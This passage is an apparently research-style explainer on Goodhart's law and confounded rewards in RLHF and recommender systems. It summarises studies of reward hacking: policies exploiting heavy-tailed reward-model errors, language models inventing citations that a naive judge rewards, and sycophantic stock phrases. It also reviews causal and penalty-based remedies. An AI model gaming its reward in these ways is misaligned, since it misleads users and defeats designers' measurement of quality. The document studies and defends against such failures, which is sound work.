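
m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

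The fraction is the amount of goal gained for each extra unit of metric. Four cases show how much it can vary:

| Variance of quality (a) | Variance of popularity (b) | Covariance (c) | Quality gained per unit of metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.25 |

In the first row, selection mostly raises popularity, but quality still improves a little. In the second row, each extra unit of quality comes with 1.5 fewer units of popularity on average, which lowers the score by half a unit. Selecting for high scores therefore lowers quality. The fall is proportional to m from the start, so no amount of selection is safe.

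The last row has the same negative covariance but the opposite result. Popularity varies too little to outweigh quality, so an option with a high score must have especially high quality to make up for its low popularity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that selection on normally distributed variables is "benign", meaning that the goal keeps rising without limit even though its correlation with the metric, among the selected options, shrinks to zero. But they assume that a is greater than b, which rules out the harmful case. The covariance c is at least −√(ab), and √(ab) is less than a when a is greater than b, so a + c is always positive. The second row of the table is possible only because popularity varies more than quality.

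Designers who reward clicks or likes cannot take that assumption for granted, and the topic example violates it. The two topics had qualities of 4 and 8 and gained 10 and 2 clicks from popularity, so with equal numbers of posts the variances are 4 and 16 and the covariance is −8. The fraction is then (4 − 8) / (4 + 16 − 16) = −1. Two topics do not form a normal distribution, but the result is still correct, because quality fell by one unit with each extra click.

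A formula of this kind describes how quality and popularity occur together but does not explain why. In their 2025 workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a model can end up with a proxy that is misaligned with the goal if it learns from causally structured data without taking the structure into account. They distinguish three structures: an ordinary confounder, a new one they call "mirror confounding", and a cascade. Variances and covariances alone would not be enough to tell which structure had produced the data, and a policy that changes its behaviour may break the pattern they summarise.

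### Rare but enormous errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values, though rare, are far more common than an exponential decline would allow. Follower counts and viral posts produce extreme values that a normal distribution almost never would, so heavy-tailed errors are a better model for much social media data.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the case where the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the metric's error is independent of the goal and follows a power law. Moderate selection on the metric raises the goal. Strong selection undoes the improvement, and in the limit the selected options are no better than random ones, because an enormous score almost always results from an enormous error. Their rule of thumb for such cases is that if the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than roughly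 the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

A KL penalty may not prevent this harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily small. Suppose one in a trillion of the original model's answers scores at least a million. A new policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 1,000, with a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.02. Because 99.9% of its answers are unchanged, the new policy may be no more useful than the original.

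The same paper shows that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They caution that real errors are probably not independent of quality, and that rewards from other sources may well be heavy-tailed. Raw engagement counts are an obvious candidate. Training might also never find the policies their proof describes, since many other policies score well.

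The heavy-tailed case gets worse when the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse an example in which large errors are more likely when the goal is low. Selecting on the metric then drives the goal towards its minimum. A lighter tail speeds this up, because only an option with a very low goal then has much chance of a huge error. One would expect the reverse from the independent case. With a scale of 1 and a threshold of 10, the expected goal is roughly 0.01 if the tail's shape parameter is 3, and roughly 0.001 if it is 4, which means a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

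### What to expect from each route

The familiar curve, a rise followed by a fall, requires the proxy to point at least partly in the right direction at the start. With misplaced credit it may not. In the style example, the log was half style A and half style B. As training moves the policy towards style A, the designers see one thing and the readers another:

| Share of posts in style A | Predicted clicks | Real clicks |
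|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 14 |
| 75% | 15 | 13.5 |
| 100% | 16 | 13 |

Real clicks fall from the first step, so no amount of training improves on the starting policy. The angle between the learned reward and the true one, as Karwowski and colleagues define it, is more than 90 degrees, so their guarantee of an initial improvement does not apply. Other cases of misplaced credit are milder. If style A had no effect on clicks, real clicks would stay level while the prediction rose. If the policy learned something useful along with the wrong style, such as writing clearer headlines, real clicks might rise before they fell.

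When a policy chooses the extraneous cause, quality can rise before it falls, or fall from the start. In the effort example, quality rose to 1/3 before falling, because the policy could at first improve quality and popularity together. In the topic example, quality fell immediately because every popular post replaced a better niche one. Real clicks rose throughout in both examples.

The chatbot trained on hearts provides the closest thing to a measured curve of this kind in a deployed product. Its helpfulness score was already lower at the smallest tested weight on predicted hearts, so the results show no initial gain, though a smaller weight might have produced one. The helpfulness scores also came from a reward model, so they are a proxy too.

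The harm from popularity feedback depends on time as well as training. Users lost one unit of quality each time the greedy recommender showed item X, so the total loss kept growing even while the policy stayed the same. Optimising harder could have helped, because a recommender that planned far enough ahead would have switched to the better item.

Whether the harm grows depends on whether the recommender predicts the feedback correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drifted towards whatever the system had recommended, and a designer who underestimated the drift. The designer tested 100,000 versions of the recommender with a metric that correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The top-scoring version gave the user a satisfaction of 986, while the best version available would have given 56,539.

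## Can the confounder be taken out of the reward?

Early stopping limits the damage from a confounded reward but does not correct the reward. To correct it, designers first have to find which feature is distorting it.

### Testing a suspected feature

One test is to compare outputs that are equal on the suspected confounder and see whether one kind still gets a higher reward. Naboulsi (2026) used this test in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* while investigating why language models invent sources. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and main analyses before querying any model.

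One experiment used a deliberately naive judge. Its only inputs were the number of citations in a text, how well they followed a standard format, and how plausible their authors and venues looked. It did not check whether the cited works existed. Naboulsi trained it on text from one family of language models and tested it on 3,600 pairs of texts from another. Each pair had one text from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and one from the same model after further training to follow instructions.

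| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Judge prefers the further-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,600 | 85.78% |
| Citation counts differ by at most one | 2,283 | 78.76% |
| Citation counts are equal | 904 | 51.55% |

The middle row is a weak control because a pair still counted as matched when one text had no citations and the other had one. That was the most common difference, since the base model averaged 0.09 citations per text and the further-trained model averaged 1.31. When the counts are equal, the preference almost disappears, and Naboulsi concludes that the judge was rewarding the number of citations.

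That conclusion is sound for the judge's overall preference, but the test provides little evidence about the other features. The judge scored 856 of the 904 equal pairs as ties, and each tie counts as half a win. Only about 190 of the base model's texts had any citations, so in at least 700 of the equal pairs the judge had no citations to compare. In the 48 pairs that weren't ties, it chose the further-trained model 38 times. Plausible-looking citations may still matter when two texts cite equally often, but 48 pairs are too few to estimate how much. Naboulsi also added the equal-count comparison after seeing that the registered one was too loose.

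Changing the suspected feature directly avoids the shortage of matched pairs. In another experiment, Naboulsi gave the same models the same questions with different instructions. The further-trained models invented at least one citation in an estimated 34% of answers to a plain question, 45% when the prompt asked for a long answer, and 74% when it asked for citations. Length therefore explains only part of the increase. The experiment does not show that a reward taught the models to invent sources, because a model that was only following the instruction might do the same.

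Designers can test a reward model in the same way, by adding hashtags to a post or padding to an answer, leaving the rest unchanged, and seeing whether the reward changes. But they can only test features they have thought of, and the test doesn't show whether the reward should respond to those features.

### When users' aims affect both prompts and preferences

Sometimes the confounder is a characteristic of the people who supply the preferences. Chatbot users often write a prompt, see two answers and choose one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that a user's aim can affect both the prompt and the choice:

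prompt ← user's aim → preferred answer

In one example, medical experts ask about niche topics and prefer detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on these choices could learn that jargon is the right way to answer niche medical questions, and then reward jargon even when a worried patient asks such a question.

To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset with two parts. In one, people made ordinary requests and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmless answer. Other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as which answer to an ordinary request is more harmless. These labels made it possible to vary ρ, the share of training examples in which the user's aim matched the type of prompt. At ρ = 0.5, aim and prompt type are unrelated, and at ρ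 = 1 they always match.

They trained three reward models on 30,000 examples for each value of ρ, and gave all three the user's aim as an input. The standard model processes the aim together with the text. A two-headed model first summarises the text as a list of 512 numbers, without using the aim, and then applies a separate predictor for each aim. The full remedy adds an adversary, a network trained to predict the user's aim from the summary. Training penalises summaries from which the adversary predicts the aim correctly, which should remove information about the type of prompt.

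The table gives the percentage of new pairs that each model ranked correctly. In "mismatched" pairs, the aim did not match the type of prompt.

| ρ | Standard, matched | Standard, mismatched | Two-headed, mismatched | With adversary, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 0.8 | 63.7 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.9 | 64.2 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 1.0 | 64.1 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

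When aims and prompts always matched in training, breaking the link cut the standard model's accuracy from 64.1% to 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. At ρ = 0.8, the full remedy beat the standard model by 4.6 points on mismatched pairs. Most of that gain probably didn't come from removing confounding, because the remedy was already 3.7 points ahead at ρ = 0.5, where there was no confounding to remove. Comparing the two-headed model with and without the adversary gives a better estimate of the adversary's contribution, which was 0.8 points at ρ = 0.5 and 2.7 at ρ = 0.8.

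The remedy brought no gain at ρ = 1, because the training data then had no examples of people judging helpfulness on harmful prompts, so no model could learn what those people would prefer. Operators of real services also rarely know their users' aims. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, and they regard randomly assigning prompts and answers to people as the gold standard.

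Their second experiment shows that credit can go to the wrong feature even without a confounder. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% with no correlation to 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so correlations strong enough to cause this problem occur in ordinary data. More data reduces the problem, unlike confounding, because each additional conflicting pair helps to separate the two features.

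Differences in how often people respond can also distort the reward. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) studies users who copy a chatbot's answer, and treats a copy as evidence both that the user liked the answer and that the user acted on it. Suppose people like 60% of answers both to factual questions and in casual conversation. If they copy half of the factual answers they like but only one in 30 of the conversational ones, the copy rates are 30% and 2%. A reward model trained on copies would greatly overrate factual answers. Dividing each copy rate by the chance that users copy an answer they like would give 60% for both, but designers would need other evidence to estimate that chance, because a low copy rate could also mean that people disliked the answers.

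### Making the reward independent of a chosen feature

When designers know which feature is misleading a reward model, they can train the model to ignore it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, do this by adding a penalty to the usual training. For length, the method sorts answers into bins from short to long and compares the rewards in every pair of bins. Training then minimises

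error in predicting preferences + λ × sum of the differences between bins,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy. It searches a family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between two bins, so it can detect differences in the spread of rewards as well as in their average.

The method has two versions. The unconditional version compares all the answers in each bin. The conditional version compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones.

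The difference between the conditional and unconditional penalties matters in Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, where they added "Yes, you are right" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If a perfect reward model gave every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, answers with the phrase would average 0.8 and answers without it 0.2. The unconditional penalty would therefore push even a perfect model away from the right scores. The conditional penalty would be zero, because preferred answers would score 1 with or without the phrase. This may explain why the conditional version worked better in that experiment.

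Wang and colleagues also tested the penalty on a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. They altered the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular subject, such as food in the restaurant reviews. In another test, they measured how much age, race and gender affected the model's answers to questions such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant.

| | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
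|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 sampled answers had the phrase | 92.67% | 62.64% | 19.78% |
| Bias from mentions of price, restaurant reviews | 18.88 | 6.86 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy when a review mentions price | 71.5% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Average accuracy on film reviews that mention a tested subject | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Average discrimination score (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

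Both versions reduced the biases, but neither was best in every case. On film reviews, the model trained with the conditional penalty was only slightly more accurate than chance. A model that is often wrong can have a low bias score without having learned what makes a review positive.

The sycophancy result is also less impressive than it looks. A prompt counted only if all 50 sampled answers had the phrase. A model that used the phrase in a random 97% of its answers would meet that standard on only about 22% of prompts, so a fall from 92.67% to 19.78% could reflect a small change in how often the phrase appeared. The user in the prompts also suggested the correct answer, so the experiment tested whether the model dropped a habitual phrase, not whether it stopped agreeing with false claims.

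For length, both versions of Wang and colleagues' method did better than an ordinary reward model with a simple length penalty. But the method removes only the features that designers name. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a strong length penalty produced more confident and less accurate answers, which suggests that a policy may exploit another feature instead.

### Letting the model find the irrelevant features

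Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid having to name the misleading features. Their system, CausalRM, works as follows:

1. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder divides this information between two new lists, which Yang and colleagues call causal and non-causal.
3. The reward model predicts people's choices from the causal list alone. A penalty discourages that list from holding more information than it needs.
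4. An adversary tries to predict the same choices from the non-causal list, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
5. A decoder tries to rebuild the original numbers from both lists, which stops the encoder from simply discarding information.

If length does not help predict people's choices, the penalty in step 3 should remove it from the causal list, and step 5 should move it to the non-causal list.

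Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two alternatives. GoalRM has extra training to separate its internal representations of good and bad answers. InfoRM compresses the information, as in step 3, but does not divide it. The first three rows of the table show results on datasets that differ from the training data. For the last row, the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data.

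| | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy, mathematics | 83.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy, dialogue | 59.7% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Correct answers from the trained policy, mathematics | 83.1% | 88.5% | 49.9% | 89.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost to the planted phrase | 11.4 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

The third row is the most convincing because its scores come from checking the policy's answers against known solutions, not from another model's judgment. CausalRM beat the standard reward model by 6.5 points there, but beat GoalRM by only 1.1. InfoRM's reward model was about as accurate as the others, yet the policy trained on it scored far below the 80.0% it had reached before reinforcement learning. A reward model's accuracy on existing answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform.

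This training can't guarantee that what it labels "causal" is actually causal. The encoder learns what matters only from people's recorded choices. If a confounder makes length predict those choices, step 3 encourages the reward model's use of length, and step 4 pushes length out of the non-causal list. A confounder that reliably predicts the choices should therefore end up in the list labeled causal.

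By this reasoning, CausalRM should have relied on the planted phrase too, but it mostly did not. Compression may be the reason, since InfoRM also lost much less accuracy than the standard model. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the protection extends to a confounder that affects a whole text, such as a famous author's style.

### A simulation with a known answer

A simulation lets researchers compare a repaired reward with the true one. In the earlier simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, a hidden variable affects both length and quality. Ordinary regression on length and a noisy measure of quality gives each unit of length a weight of about 0.53, so ten units of padding would raise the predicted reward by about 5.3. The paper's causal reward model gives length a weight of about 0, which is correct because people in the simulation care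 only about quality.

That model uses double machine learning. To estimate the effect of an action, this method predicts both the action and the outcome from the confounders, subtracts each prediction from the actual value, and relates the two remainders. It works well when the confounders are in the data. In another of the paper's simulations, with a recorded confounder and a true effect of 0.5, the method's average error was below 0.002, while ordinary regression was off by about 0.31 however large the sample.

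The simulation of length is harder because the hidden variable is never observed. There, the method subtracts the parts of measured quality and preference that length predicts, then relates the remainders. If the relationships are linear, this gives measured quality the same weight as ordinary regression would, but it doesn't estimate the effect of length. The weight of 0 on length therefore seems to come from leaving length out of the reward, which is right only because length has no effect in this simulation.

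Designers who did not already know that length has no effect of its own on quality could find out by varying length at random. They could also measure quality more accurately, since with a perfect measure, ordinary regression would give length a weight of zero.

### Limiting the damage from hidden confounders

With a hidden confounder, logged data are consistent with a range of values for each policy. Kallus and Zhou give a method for choosing a policy that is safe across that range.

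The starting point is a standard way to correct a log, which weights each case by 1 divided by the probability of the logged action, given the recorded information. In the earlier log of 100 posts, each style makes up half, so every post would get a weight of 2 if the popularity column were missing. But popular accounts used style A with a probability of 0.8, so their style A posts should get a weight of 1.25, while those from other accounts should get 5.

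Kallus and Zhou assume that the true odds of an action differ from the recorded odds by at most a factor of Γ (the Greek letter gamma). If the recorded weight is W, the true weight then lies between

1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1).

A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. For each candidate policy, the method finds the weights within these limits that make that policy look worst compared with a baseline, such as current practice. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case. If no candidate is sure to improve on the baseline, the method keeps the baseline.

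Suppose the company currently uses each style half the time and is considering a switch to style A. The worst case for the switch combines the lowest plausible value for style A with the highest plausible value for style B:

| Γ | Lowest average clicks for style A | Highest average clicks for style B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 | Switch to style A |
| 2 | 14.7 | 13.3 | Switch to style A |
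| 3 | 13.7 | 14.3 | Keep the current mix |
| 4 | 13 | 15 | Keep the current mix |

The correct value of Γ is 4, because popular accounts had odds of 4 to 1 of using style A, while the log as a whole shows even odds. At that value, the worst-case estimate equals the true value. The company avoids falling from 14 clicks to 13, but it does not discover that style B would bring 15, because the log is also consistent with style B being worse. If the company set Γ at 2, it would make the same mistake as before.

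Kallus and Zhou prove that if Γ is large enough, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. No one can tell from the data whether Γ is large enough. One way to choose it is to see how much a recorded variable, such as age, changes the odds of treatment, and then ask whether anything unrecorded could change them more.

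Kallus and Zhou's hormone therapy example shows how large a hidden confounder's effect can be. An observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel randomised trial, heart disease rose so much among the women taking hormones that the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. One explanation is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better. Kallus and Zhou's method improved on the baseline in a test where the standard methods did harm, though the test's outcomes were partly artificial.

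*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumption about the odds. It derives exact formulas for the worst case and bounds how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best available one. Such guarantees cover only the recorded outcome, so a policy guaranteed not to reduce clicks, for example, may still reduce quality.

### Removing quality along with popularity

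Adjustment can also remove what designers want to reward. Suppose likes measure quality perfectly and two authors have equally large audiences. One always posts at quality 9. The other alternates between 1 and 5, for an average of 3. If the designers subtract each author's average, every post from the better author scores 0, while the other author's posts of quality 5 score +2. A model trained on these scores would learn to imitate posts of quality 5 over posts of quality 9.

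Walter's training has this weakness because the account average that Krishnan and Evans subtract reflects both audience size and how well the author usually writes.

A better baseline would predict engagement from the size of the audience alone. In the example, accounts of this size average 6, so the better author's posts would score +3 and the other author's best posts −1. This only partly solves the problem, because good writing attracts followers, so adjusting for audience size can also remove some of the credit for writing well.

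The other repairs have the same problem. An unconditional length penalty makes long and short answers score alike even if the long ones are better. Comparing citations only within a field removes the advantage of being in a large field, but it also treats the average paper in every field as equally good. Designers therefore need to decide which differences reflect quality before they remove any, and they cannot decide this from the metric alone.

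### Matching remedies to routes

Even a perfect estimate of what causes clicks would not stop a policy from choosing popular topics, so the right remedy depends on how the failure arises:

| Remedy | Misplaced credit | Choosing the extraneous cause | Popularity feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise actions | Corrects it | Does not help unless the trial also measures quality | Helps if items start with equal popularity or the trial measures quality |
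| Adjust for the confounder | Corrects it if the log records the confounder and covers all the actions | Does not help | Can correct old logs, but does not stop the feedback |
| Measure a better outcome | Does not help if the same confounder affects the new outcome | Corrects it to the extent that the outcome captures quality | Reveals the better item, once users have seen it |
| Restrict the choice of topic or item | Does not help | Prevents it for the choices that designers restrict | Limits how much popularity the policy can build up |
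| Reserve exposure for unpopular items | Helps to fill gaps in the log | Does not help if popular items really bring more clicks | Gives better items a chance to catch up |

Designers can randomise without involving a whole service. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose generating pairs of answers that differ in a single feature and asking people to choose between them. The choices would show directly whether people prefer longer answers, for example, and designers could use them to correct a reward model trained on ordinary logs.

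Adding a better outcome measure to the reward changes the policy's choice only if the measure has enough weight. Suppose expert readers can rate quality in the topic example, and the designers reward clicks plus w times the rating. The popular topic (14 clicks, quality 4) then earns 14 + 4w and the niche topic (10 clicks, quality 8) earns 10 + 8w, so the policy chooses the niche topic only if w is above 1. With a smaller weight, the designers would pay for the ratings without changing the policy's behaviour.

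Restricting the policy's choices is easier because it doesn't require measuring quality. If the policy has to post equally often on both topics, average quality stays at 6 instead of falling to 4, and the policy can still gain clicks by writing better posts but not by changing its mix of topics. But the restriction covers only the choices that designers anticipate. Within a topic, a policy could still add celebrity names to gain clicks, as Bie and colleagues feared.

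Reserving some showings for the better item helps when a recommender would otherwise never show it. In the example where popularity stops growing at 8, item X reaches 13 clicks per showing and item Y starts at 7. If the platform reserves every fifth showing for Y, then after 35 showings Y gets 14 clicks per showing, and the greedy policy switches to it. But if X's popularity could reach 10, X would keep its lead, and the platform would have to measure quality as well.
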